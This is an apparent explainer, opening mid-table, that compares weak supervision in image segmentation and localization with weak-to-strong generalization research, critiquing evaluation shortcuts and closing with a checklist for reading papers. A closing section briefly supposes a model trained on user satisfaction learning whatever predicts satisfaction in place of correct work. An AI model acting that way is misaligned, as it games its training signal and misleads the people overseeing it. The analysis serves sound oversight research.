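|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| 500 | Yes | 67.5 | 67.2 |
| 1,000 | No | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| 5,000 | No | 68.7 | 67.6 |
| 5,000 | Yes | 69.2 | 67.1 |

The pseudo-masks improved by 3.1 points from the top row to the bottom, but the network's score stayed within half a point. The network scored 67.1 in both the top and bottom rows, so if we compared the two columns directly, it would seem to beat its masks by 1.0 point in the top row and fall 2.1 points short of them in the bottom row.

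A like-for-like test scores everything on the same new images:

1. Take validation images that neither the pseudo-mask process nor the network has trained on, and give the process their tags.
2. Score the resulting pseudo-masks against ground truth. This is the teacher score.
3. Score the network on the same images without the tags.
4. Score the network again after using the tags to rule out absent classes.

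Comparing the scores from steps 2 and 4 shows whether training improved on the pseudo-masks, since both predictions use the tags. Step 3 shows how well the network will work on new photographs, which have no tags. Suppose the pseudo-masks score 72.0 and the network scores 70.5 without tags and 73.0 with them. The network has corrected some of its labels' errors, but the 1.0 point it gained is less than the 2.5 points it loses without the tags. With boxes, the equivalent of step 4 is to set every pixel outside the boxes to background.

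### Ground truth hidden in the tuning

A method trained only on weak labels still depends on ground truth if someone used ground truth to choose its settings. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem in methods that learn from tags to locate the one labeled object in an image. Researchers had proposed several ways to make class activation maps (CAM) cover more of the object, and the best reported score on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%.

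These methods had more settings than CAM, and their inventors had chosen the settings in different ways. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), an extended version of the same study, lists how they chose one important setting, the threshold that turns a heat map into a box. The CAM paper used 20% of the map's maximum, and the CutMix paper used 15%. One team chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", another ran a grid search, and several compared settings on the test images. If two methods produce equally good maps but one spreads its values more widely, a fixed threshold of 20% can make the method with the wider spread look better.

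Choe and colleagues argue that such choices can't be made from tags alone. If photographs tagged "duck" nearly always show water but often hide the duck's feet, water is stronger evidence for the tag than feet are. Even if a model scored each patch of the image exactly by how strongly it predicts the tag, no threshold on those scores would keep the feet and drop the water.

They therefore allowed every method the same small amount of ground truth and split each dataset into three parts. They used the largest part, which had only tags, for training, a small part with 5 to 10 boxes or masks per class for choosing settings, and the test set only for the final score. They tested CAM and five later methods on three datasets with three network architectures, trying 30 random combinations of settings each time, which took about 9,000 GPU hours. To remove the effect of the threshold, they scored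 boxes at whichever threshold worked best for each method. This uses the test set's ground truth, but in the same way for every method.

| Method | Average score over three datasets |
|---|---|
| Fixed blob in the center of the image, no learning | 52.3 |
| CAM | 63.8 |
| Five later methods | 62.7 to 64.0 |
| Model trained on the few boxes or masks | 75.7 |

The later methods barely improved on CAM. The last row shows a simple model that trained on the 5 to 10 labeled images per class instead of using them to choose settings. On CUB it scored 92.0, compared with 70.8 for the best results from tags. CUB is an unusually favorable case for this model because every image shows a bird, so even one labeled image per class gives it 200 birds to learn from. On ImageNet the margin was smaller (66.3 against 63.8), and the model needed 8 to 10 labeled images per class to overtake CAM.

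Some of the later methods were very sensitive to their settings. On CUB, ACoL's scores had a standard deviation of 11.9 points over the 30 trials, and random settings often gave worse results than the blob in the center. Choe and colleagues recommend CAM for people with no boxes. For people with a few, they suggest that training on the boxes is probably better than using them to tune settings. They later advised against reporting the best version of a network saved during training, because scores fluctuate a lot in the early epochs and the peak is partly noise.

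Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, found the same pattern on a new and harder dataset. The dataset has 138,000 tagged photographs of 500 animal species and 25,000 other photographs with manually checked boxes. CAM scored 60.2, and the five later methods scored between 55.3 and 60.7. Two models trained on 25 boxes per species scored 78.6 and 83.6.

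Training on broader classes did help. Replacing species with a coarser level of the biological classification, such as order, raised CAM's score by up to 5.1 points, far more than switching to any later method did. But choosing the right level also requires bounding boxes. When Cole and colleagues used the broadest classes, the classifier's accuracy was excellent but its localization was poor. Someone with only tags would see the accuracy and might choose the wrong level.

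Choe and colleagues point out that weakly supervised detection and segmentation could have the same problem, although they didn't test them.

Weak-to-strong researchers face a similar temptation, because they have the ground truth that they hide from the student. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

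Holding out tasks helps because the method with the best score among many probably benefited from chance. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good methods and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. This inflation should disappear on tasks that weren't used to choose the method. The footnote mentions only language tasks, so the results on chess puzzles and human preferences are less protected against it.

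People who use weak labels because no ground truth exists can't tune this way, so they will probably get lower scores than published results that depend on such choices, including when to stop training. Choosing settings with held-out labels from the teacher, as in the DomainNet experiments, is closer to real use.

### Training on the clean labels alone

If you have enough ground truth to tune a method, you can also train on it alone and see how well the model does without weak labels. Yi and colleagues did this on PASCAL VOC with different numbers of full masks. The table gives the validation mIoU of a DeepLabV2 network with a ResNet-101 backbone.

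| Images with full masks | Masks only | Masks and tags | Gain from tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58.3 | 69.5 | 11.2 |
| 400 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 6.7 |
| 800 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,464 | 74.6 | 77.1 | 2.5 |
| All 10,582 | 76.5 | | |

The network already reached 97.5% of the fully supervised score with 1,464 masks and no tags. A paper that reported only the 77.1 and the 76.5 would make the tags look far more important than they were.

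The table also suggests that the choice between drawing more masks and adding tags depends on the network. Going from 800 masks to 1,464 raised the score by 6.5 points, while adding tags for more than 9,000 images to the 800 masks raised it by 3.2. At the annotation times that Bearman and colleagues estimated, the extra masks would take about 44 hours and the tags over 50. With an older VGG-16 backbone, however, the extra masks added 5.9 points and the tags 8.3. These results probably come from single training runs.

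Weak labels can also make a model worse. Li (2021), in *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning*, warns that this can happen with all three of Zhou's kinds of weak supervision, whereas more data typically helps in ordinary supervised learning. The experiments of Yi and colleagues contain a clear example, again with the VGG-16 backbone:

| Training data | mIoU |
|---|---|
| 1,464 full masks only | 62.5 |
| Full masks and raw pseudo-masks from CAM | 57.4 |
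| Full masks and pseudo-masks without the suspicious pixels | 62.8 |
| Full masks and corrected pseudo-masks | 67.5 |

Adding 9,000 images with raw pseudo-masks lowered the score by 5.1 points. Yi and colleagues then used a network trained on the full masks to find suspicious pixels, meaning those whose pseudo-label gave it a high loss. They report that leaving these pixels out gained 5.4 points, but that is relative to the raw pseudo-masks. The gain over the full masks alone is only 0.3 points. Correcting the suspicious labels improved the score more than leaving them out.

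### Claims to beat full supervision

Some papers report that a model trained on weak labels beat one trained on ground truth. This can happen, for example, if the ground truth contains errors that the weak labels avoid. But the comparison means little unless both models used the same network, images and pretrained parts. The result should also hold on a test set that nobody used for tuning.

Yi and colleagues claim that their network beat full supervision on the VOC validation images, where it scored 77.1 against 76.5 for a network trained on full masks. On the test images, it scored 77.2 against 79.7, a deficit of 2.5 points. The validation lead also depends on the baseline. Colamonaco and colleagues list the same test score of 79.7 for a DeepLabV2 trained on full masks, but a validation score of 77.7, which is higher than Yi and colleagues' 77.1.

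Their explanation is that the corrected pseudo-masks include some objects that the annotators missed. This is plausible on VOC because most training masks come from a separate collection and may be less complete than the validation masks. If the validation masks were missing the same kinds of object, the network would lose points for finding them.

On MS COCO, Yi and colleagues report 29.6 mIoU with 1,293 full masks plus tags, compared with 29.5 with full masks for all 80,000 or so training images. The same network scored 29.1 with 10,348 masks alone, so training on about eight times as many masks added only 0.4 points. Something other than the labels, such as the old VGG-16 backbone, was probably limiting the network, so matching its fully supervised score is weak evidence that tags can replace masks.

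*Through the Looking Glass* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) covers few-shot segmentation, where a model outlines a new class of object after seeing one or five example images. Most methods get masks for the examples, but the paper's model, TLG, gets only image-level labels and uses CLIP to turn them into pseudo-masks. The paper describes TLG as the first such model to outperform fully supervised ones with the same backbone. On a VOC benchmark with one example and a ResNet-50 backbone, TLG scored 77.2, and the best two models trained on masks scored 74.1 and 71.9.

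The backbone is the same, but the rest of the model differs. TLG also takes in text descriptions of each class through CLIP, and it combines features from different layers in a new way. Without its three new modules it scored 66.4, and the layer-combining module alone raised this to 74.2. These gains come from the design and from CLIP, so a version of TLG trained on real masks might have gained as much or more. Ma and colleagues report no such version, so there is no ceiling to compare TLG with. Some of the competing models also use large pretrained models (one is built on SAM), so TLG isn't the only one that draws on outside knowledge.

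The claim is also weaker on COCO. TLG beat the best model trained on masks in only one of four comparisons there:

| Backbone | Examples | TLG, image-level labels | Best model trained on masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 50.4 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 51.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 51.6 | 56.0 |

Weak labels can beat full masks more easily when both get the same annotation time, as points did in the 60-hour comparison by Bearman and colleagues. Such a comparison deliberately trains the two networks on different numbers of images, so its results should include the annotation hours next to the scores.

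## Where published work has confused the two

Readers can draw wrong conclusions from correct scores if they apply findings about one kind of weak label to the other. This is an easy mistake to make because the two fields share vocabulary. Burns and colleagues call learning from a weaker model a special type of weakly supervised learning, a term vision researchers also use for learning from image tags.

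The statement is correct under Zhou's broad definition, since a weak model's labels are a difficult case of inaccurate supervision. Burns and colleagues compare the problem to removing bias from training data. Most research on bias deals with known biases, such as worse performance on a minority group, but nobody has a list of the mistakes caused by a weak model's limited ability.

The confusion starts when someone applies a conclusion that depends on true labels to a weak model's guesses, or the reverse. For example, a rule that the student must never contradict its label suits reliable tags but not a small classifier's guesses. Conversely, research on weak-to-strong generalization suggests rewarding a student for keeping its own confident predictions. If a reliable tag has ruled out cows, a student that confidently predicts "cow" is wrong, and the reward strengthens the mistake.

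### Labels from hand-written rules

"Weak supervision" can also mean programmatic weak supervision, in which people write many short rules that each label some of the examples, and software such as Snorkel combines their labels. The rule that labeled film reviews by counting "incredible" and "horrible" would be one such rule.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) treats labels from rules and labels from a small model as two settings of one problem, in which a less capable source supervises a more capable model. In both settings, the more capable model's improvement was correlated with the same property of the data. This grouping is sound because a rule, like a small model, computes its label from the input alone and makes the same mistake whenever it is given the same input.

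One conclusion doesn't carry over, however. With several rules, we can estimate how accurate each one is without any ground truth. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and each rule is better than chance, equally accurate on both answers, and independent of the others in its errors. If rules 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and agree on a share q₁₂ of the examples, then

$$2q_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

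Three rules give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. For example, if rules 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, rules 1 and 3 agree 66%, and rules 2 and 3 agree 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so rule 1 is right 90% of the time.

With only one weak model, there are no other labels to compare its labels with. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which studies labels that a vision-language model produces for medical images, points out that most modern pseudo-labeling has only one teacher and therefore no disagreement to learn from. Adding a second small model trained on the same data wouldn't help much, because its errors wouldn't be independent of the first model's.

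### Random errors in place of a weak labeler's

Guo and colleagues, who introduced AdaptConf, examine weak-to-strong generalization in several scenarios, including learning with noisy labels. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric and asymmetric noise. Symmetric noise replaces some labels with other classes chosen at random. Asymmetric noise changes some labels to a related class, such as truck to automobile, bird to airplane, or cat to dog and vice versa. They then used an 18-layer network to teach a 34-layer one.

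| Data and noise | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Student with plain distillation | Student with AdaptConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 95.80 | 96.13 | 95.90 | 96.13 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 92.98 | 93.69 | 93.54 | 93.69 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 76.16 | 78.20 | 77.61 | 78.64 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 73.20 | 74.80 | 75.49 | 75.61 |

This experiment has two sources of bad labels, and only the smaller network is a weak labeler. Its mistakes come from its limited capability, whereas the corrupted labels come from a random process that has no capability limits for a student to surpass.

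The difference matters because a student can often recover from random errors if it sees enough data. If symmetric noise replaces half of the CIFAR-10 labels with wrong ones, a dog image still has a 50% chance of being labeled "dog" and about a 5.6% chance of getting each of the nine wrong labels. A student that learns these probabilities exactly will still rank "dog" first. But if the labels come from a small model that calls every small dog a cat, a student that learns them exactly will make the same mistake, and more images of small dogs will only make it more confident.

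According to *From Theory to Decision Rule*, earlier theoretical work shows that random label errors raise the number of examples a model needs, while asymmetric or input-dependent errors cause a bias that persists however much data there is, unless the method explicitly corrects for it. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly proves, within its mathematical framework, that a student trained on a weak teacher's labels doesn't converge on the correct function as the data grows.

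Guo and colleagues' results hold for noisy labels, but they provide little evidence about learning from a less capable labeler. Asymmetric noise is closer to such a labeler's errors because it swaps labels between classes that look alike, but it doesn't depend on the individual image. The paper's better evidence comes from the runs in which the student had only the smaller network's labels.

### SAM as the weak teacher

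Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, trained a network to outline cell nuclei in slices of rat brain. Each slice contains more than 250,000 cells. The images have many channels, each showing where a different stain or marker has attached. Two show the nuclei, and others show which type of cell a nucleus belongs to. Nuclei often overlap and can be hard to separate using the nuclear stains alone.

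The method has four steps:

1. Cut the slice into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and have SAM outline everything in the two nuclear channels.
2. Use simple rules to discard duplicates and masks that merge several nuclei.
3. Copy isolated nuclei on top of others, with random rotation and opacity, to create overlapping pairs whose outlines are known.
4. Train a version of Mask R-CNN, a standard network for instance segmentation, on eight channels. Extra outputs predict the overlapping and non-overlapping parts of each nucleus.

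Bai and colleagues call SAM the weak teacher because it lacks abilities the task requires. It can't handle overlapping nuclei, and it takes ordinary three-channel color images. They tested the models on 100 hand-annotated tiles from the other side of the same brain slice. Both scores below measure how well the predicted nuclei match the true ones, and higher is better.

| Model | Channels | Synthetic overlaps | AJI+ | Panoptic quality |
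|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, after the filtering rules | 2 | No | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Plain Mask R-CNN | 2 | No | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Plain Mask R-CNN | 2 | Yes | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Final model | 8 | Yes | 77.3 | 76.7 |

Calling SAM weak is defensible here, because a teacher is weak if it scores below the student's ceiling, and a student with eight channels could well have a ceiling above SAM's score. But Bai and colleagues didn't train a model on ground truth for all the training tiles, so we can't check. They did annotate 100 training tiles by hand, and training on those alone would have shown how much SAM's labels added.

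The second row is the closest to a weak-to-strong test, because its student had the same input channels as SAM and was trained only on SAM's filtered masks. It beat SAM by 0.3 points on one score and 1.3 on the other. The final model gained a further 1.0 and 0.7 points, but it had six more channels, a new architecture and the synthetic overlaps. The overlaps did not help the plain network, and removing either new part of the architecture lowered the scores by 0.2 to 0.4 points. No experiment tested the final model with only two channels, so much of the remaining gain may come from the extra channels rather than from generalizing beyond SAM's labels.

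Bai and colleagues also present evidence for the two effects in Lang and colleagues' theory, but this evidence has greater problems. They treat the student's lead on the 100 test tiles as coverage expansion. Lang and colleagues use that term for doing well on examples the teacher left unlabeled, but SAM could label these tiles, and the table includes its score on them.

They tested pseudolabel correction on the 100 annotated training tiles, where the error rate was 19% for SAM and 16% for the student. A prediction for an overlapping nucleus counts as correct only if it covers at least 10 pixels of the overlap. When two nuclei overlap, SAM generally leaves the overlap out of one nucleus's mask, so this criterion tests exactly what the synthetic examples taught the student.

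They then calculated Lang and colleagues' upper bound on the student's error. The student disagreed with SAM on 17% of nuclei, the expansion was 0.43, and the share of nuclei that the student treated differently from some of their neighbors was 0.15. The bound is therefore

$$0.17 + 0.19\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}\times 0.43\right) + \frac{0.38}{0.62}\times 0.15 \approx 0.33$$

The paper gives 0.32, which differs only by rounding. (The formula as printed multiplies the terms instead of adding them, which would give about 0.001.) Bai and colleagues consider 0.32 reasonably close to an observed 0.17, but 0.17 is the student's disagreement with SAM, and the student's error is 0.16. More importantly, the bound is well above SAM's own error of 0.19, so a student that copied SAM perfectly would also satisfy it, which means the theory didn't predict the improvement.

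The method does produce somewhat better outlines than SAM on a new kind of image without anyone drawing masks for training, but this result is weak evidence about how students overcome their teachers' errors.

### A definition the wrong way round

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, a doctoral thesis (Jukić, 2025), uses "weak-to-strong generalization" to mean that a weaker learner improves through imperfect supervision from a stronger source. This reverses the usual definition and would make ordinary distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one, the standard example.

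The experiment's setup may explain the mistake. The teacher is a language model whose prompt includes worked examples of the task. The student is the same model without the examples, plus a small set of trainable weights called an adapter, which adds 0.1% to 0.3% to the model's size. The teacher answers unlabeled questions, and the adapter learns to reproduce its answers. Before training, the student is weaker than the teacher. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 62.3 without examples and 75.1 with 16 of them.

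After ten passes through 100 unlabeled questions, the best version of the student outscored the prompted teacher on all nine tasks, by 2.6 to 11.9 points. With Phi 3, a smaller model, the lead was 2.5 to 10.3 points.

Jukić attributes the gains to pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion. Averaging over different prompts is also a simpler explanation for at least some of them. The prompted model's score on the sentence task had a standard deviation of 6.5 points over ten runs with different examples, so many of its mistakes depended on the prompt. The best version of the method shuffles the order of the examples before each pass, which gives the student several slightly different teachers to average over.

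The reversed definition doesn't affect the measurements, and the method may well be useful for avoiding long prompts. But the teacher and the student have the same size, pretraining and underlying weights, so the experiment can't show whether a student can outperform a much less capable teacher, which is the question Burns and colleagues asked.

### When a large model labels for a small one

Charikar and colleagues point out that the teacher in ordinary distillation is typically the larger model. The usual aim is to get most of its accuracy from a model that takes less compute to run. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for object detection in six specialized settings, including X-ray images, pig farms and aerial photographs.

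Their teacher is SAM 3, a version of SAM that accepts text prompts and returns a confidence score for each object it finds. They first fine-tune it on about 5% of the training images, which have hand-drawn boxes. SAM 3 then draws boxes on the other images, and YOLOv11, a compact detector, trains on both sets. SAM 3's boxes have less weight in the loss if they have lower confidence scores. Boxes below a certain score have no effect on the loss, but they stay in the training data so that the detector doesn't learn to treat a real object as background. On a small NVIDIA computer meant for devices such as robots, the largest detector they tested processes 188 images per second, compared with 2.9 for SAM 3.

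The table gives that detector's mean average precision, using the stricter version that averages over ten thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

| Setting | SAM 3, fine-tuned | Detector, 5% hand labels only | Detector, hand labels and SAM 3's | Detector, all hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbage sorting | 58.8 | 30.8 | 51.6 | 54.1 |
| Fruitjes (industrial images) | 64.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
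| Floating waste | 41.1 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| Aerial photographs | 27.1 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| X-ray images | 67.5 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| Pig farms | 60.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| Average | 53.2 | 45.7 | 51.6 | 57.3 |

On average, the results look like ordinary distillation, with a student slightly worse than its teacher and much faster. But in four of the six settings, SAM 3 scored below the small detector's ceiling in the last column, so SAM 3 was the weak labeler by the definition used so far, although it is by far the larger model. In three of those four, the small detector ended up better than SAM 3.

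This could pass for weak-to-strong generalization, but the detector trained on hand-drawn boxes as well as SAM 3's labels. On X-ray images, the detector scored 2.3 points higher than SAM 3, its teacher, but 3.2 points lower than the same detector trained on the 5% of hand labels alone, so adding SAM 3's labels had made it worse. Someone who compared only the teacher's and student's scores would have counted this as a success.

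*From Theory to Decision Rule* studies the same problem in medical imaging and looks for the number of correct labels beyond which adding a model's labels does harm. That number probably depends on how good the teacher is at the task. On the paper's X-ray images, adding SAM 3's labels already did harm when 5% of the correct labels were available.

Fine-tuning the teacher mattered most. Without it, SAM 3 averaged 14.9 and scored 0.1 on the X-ray images. In a garbage-sorting test, the smallest detector scored 32.7 with labels from SAM 3 without fine-tuning, compared with 37.9 with labels from a model trained only on the 5%. Fine-tuning SAM 3 raised the detector's score to 48.9, and the two uses of SAM 3's confidence added another 1.6 points.

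This work is not evidence about whether people can supervise models more capable than themselves. People can draw correct boxes for all of these images, which is why Yang and colleagues could fine-tune SAM 3 and find out where its labels did harm.

### Three terms that cause mix-ups

**Weak supervision as semi-supervised learning.** General reference works sometimes use "weak supervision" and "semi-supervised learning" as synonyms for training on a small amount of labeled data and a large amount of unlabeled data. Zhou calls this incomplete supervision, which is only one kind of weak supervision. The definition covers the experiments of Yang and colleagues but leaves out learning from tags alone, where every image has a tag and none has a mask.

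Using the narrow definition for everything leads to wrong expectations, because semi-supervised methods assume that the few labels are correct. Many also assume that examples form clusters that each belong mostly to one class. Suppose the photographs of small dogs form one cluster. If only one has a label and it is correct, a method can spread "dog" to the whole cluster. If a weak teacher labels all of them and calls 60% cats, the same method will probably spread "cat". The results of semi-supervised research are sound, but they don't transfer unless some labels are reliable.

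**Weak-to-strong consistency.** In this semi-supervised technique, "weak" and "strong" describe how heavily someone has altered an image. Tarubinga (2026), in *CW-BASS v2*, credits a method called FixMatch with introducing it and UniMatch with bringing it to segmentation. For each unlabeled photograph, the technique works like this:

1. Alter the photograph lightly, and have the teacher predict a class and a confidence for every pixel.
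2. Keep the pixels whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.95.
3. Alter the same photograph heavily, for example by changing its colors and pasting in part of another image.
4. Train the student to predict the teacher's classes for the kept pixels on the heavily altered version.

The teacher is not a smaller or less capable model. It is a running average of the student's own weights:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = d\,\theta'_t + (1-d)\,\theta_t$$

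Here θ are the student's weights, θ′ are the teacher's, and d rises to 0.996 during training. The teacher then moves 0.4% of the way towards the student at each step, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred steps.

Tarubinga examines how the choice of confidence threshold depends on the teacher. With masks for one-eighth of the PASCAL VOC training images, a fixed threshold of 0.95 gave 87.4 mIoU, close to the 87.9 reported for UniMatch V2. A more permissive rule that adapts to the teacher's confidence gave only 82.3. The teacher, which builds on DINOv2, gives 98% of pixels a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 53% for an older ResNet-50 teacher, so relaxing the threshold mostly adds the few remaining pixels, on which the newer teacher is often wrong.

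On ADE20K, a harder collection of scenes, the permissive rule scored 1.5 points higher in a single run. Tarubinga's method chooses between the two rules by checking how often the teacher's confident pixels are right. On ADE20K, they were right 98.4% of the time on the training labels but 89.3% on held-out labels. Anyone who estimates a weak teacher's accuracy from its own training images will overestimate it in the same way.

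The student that scored 87.4 had correct masks for one image in eight. A reader who takes "weak-to-strong" to mean a weak teacher might instead see the score as a remarkable recovery from bad labels. The masks also matter when comparing this score with 83.4, the best tag-only VOC score given earlier. A student that learns from a weaker model could also be trained to give consistent predictions on altered images, so the two ideas can be combined.

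In papers about large image models, "weakly supervised" often refers to pretraining on photographs from social media, where the model learns to predict the hashtags that users attached. Users choose hashtags to attract attention or make a joke as well as to describe the picture, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa might have the hashtags "#monday" and "#home" but not "#dog". As labels for the objects in a picture, hashtags are incomplete and partly wrong, and they don't give the objects' locations. CLIP's training on captions is similar.

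The people who wrote the hashtags could have named the dog, so they aren't weak labelers. Pretraining also differs from the other cases because its purpose is to teach the model useful features, and developers usually fine-tune the model on ground truth afterwards. Its final score on ImageNet, for example, shows that hashtags help a network learn those features, not that a model can learn the task from hashtags alone. Hashtag pretraining can also affect a later weak-to-strong experiment. If the student already associates pictures of dogs with "#dog", it has seen labels for the task, and the weak teacher's labels may only bring out what it already learned. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, whose pretraining text contains answers written by capable people.

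### Does a result about one problem carry over to the other?

An annotator can tag a photograph in 20 seconds, and a network trained on such tags can outline objects far more precisely than the tags describe them. This doesn't by itself show that people could supervise models whose work is beyond their own ability, even though the supervision is much poorer than the result in both cases.

The main objection is that the annotator, unlike a weak labeler, knows the full answer and can tell at a glance that a mask has left out the dog's legs. Segmentation from tags shows that true labels that are quick to make can replace many slower ones, but not that people can train a model to do work they can't judge.

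People's judgments of difficult work are sometimes more like image tags than like a weak model's guesses, because they are correct but coarse. A beginner at chess can't choose a grandmaster's moves but can see who won, and someone who can't follow a program can see that it crashed. Burns and colleagues note that many proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on special structure of this kind, such as evaluation being easier than generation.

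This reply works for tasks whose outcome anyone can check, and for those tasks research on tags offers warnings as well as methods. A network trained on "train" tags may learn to recognize rails, and a model trained on whether users were satisfied may similarly learn whatever predicts satisfaction, which isn't always correct work. The reply doesn't cover the examples that concern Burns and colleagues most, such as whether a million lines of code are safe to run or whether a model answers questions about its code honestly. A dangerous program may run without any visible fault, so nobody has a reliable label even for the whole program.

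The reverse inference starts from students that outperform their teachers. If a large pretrained model can avoid learning a small model's errors, perhaps a large segmentation network will make good masks from tags or rough pseudo-masks, regardless of the quality of those labels.

When the only labels are image tags, the student has no label errors to correct. The tag "dog" is accurate, but a mask that covers only the dog's head fits it as well as a complete one. Pseudo-masks do contain errors, but their source may be better at the task than the student, as SAM often is when annotators provide boxes, and then the student can add little.

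Networks do recover parts of objects that scattered errors in the pseudo-masks leave out. This gives some support to the view that a pretrained network already represents where objects end, so the label only has to indicate which object is wanted. Burns and colleagues explain their results the same way. But Li and Boykov's large pretrained network did far worse when color differences replaced SAM's outlines in the loss, so pretraining alone did not give it enough information about boundaries. Consistent errors are a further problem, as ADELE's results on chairs showed.

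The weak-to-strong evidence also comes mostly from tasks unlike segmentation. Burns and colleagues converted all 22 of their language datasets into questions with two possible answers. A mask requires hundreds of thousands of connected decisions, so a student's success on yes-or-no questions is little evidence that it will restore a leg missing from a mask. Testing this would require training a student on a weaker segmentation model's masks and measuring the teacher's score and the ceiling on the same new images.

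### A checklist for reading a paper

The five questions for sorting labels still apply. These are more specific to papers that use "weak" in the title or abstract:

1. What does "weak" describe? It could be the label, the labeler, the alteration of an image or the data used for pretraining.
2. Is the teacher's score below the student's ceiling? Neither the size of the two models nor the paper's names for them will tell you.
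3. What did the student have that the teacher didn't? Look for extra input channels, synthetic examples, filtering rules and outlines from another model.
4. Did the student train on any ground truth? If so, look for the score of the same student trained on that ground truth alone.
5. Did the errors come from a real labeler, or did the researchers add them at random?
6. Could the student have seen the answers in pretraining, for instance through captions or hashtags?
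7. If the paper cites a theorem, do its assumptions hold, and is the bound lower than the teacher's error?
8. If the paper relies on results from the other tradition, do those results require true labels or a student that already knows the task? Check that the same is true here.
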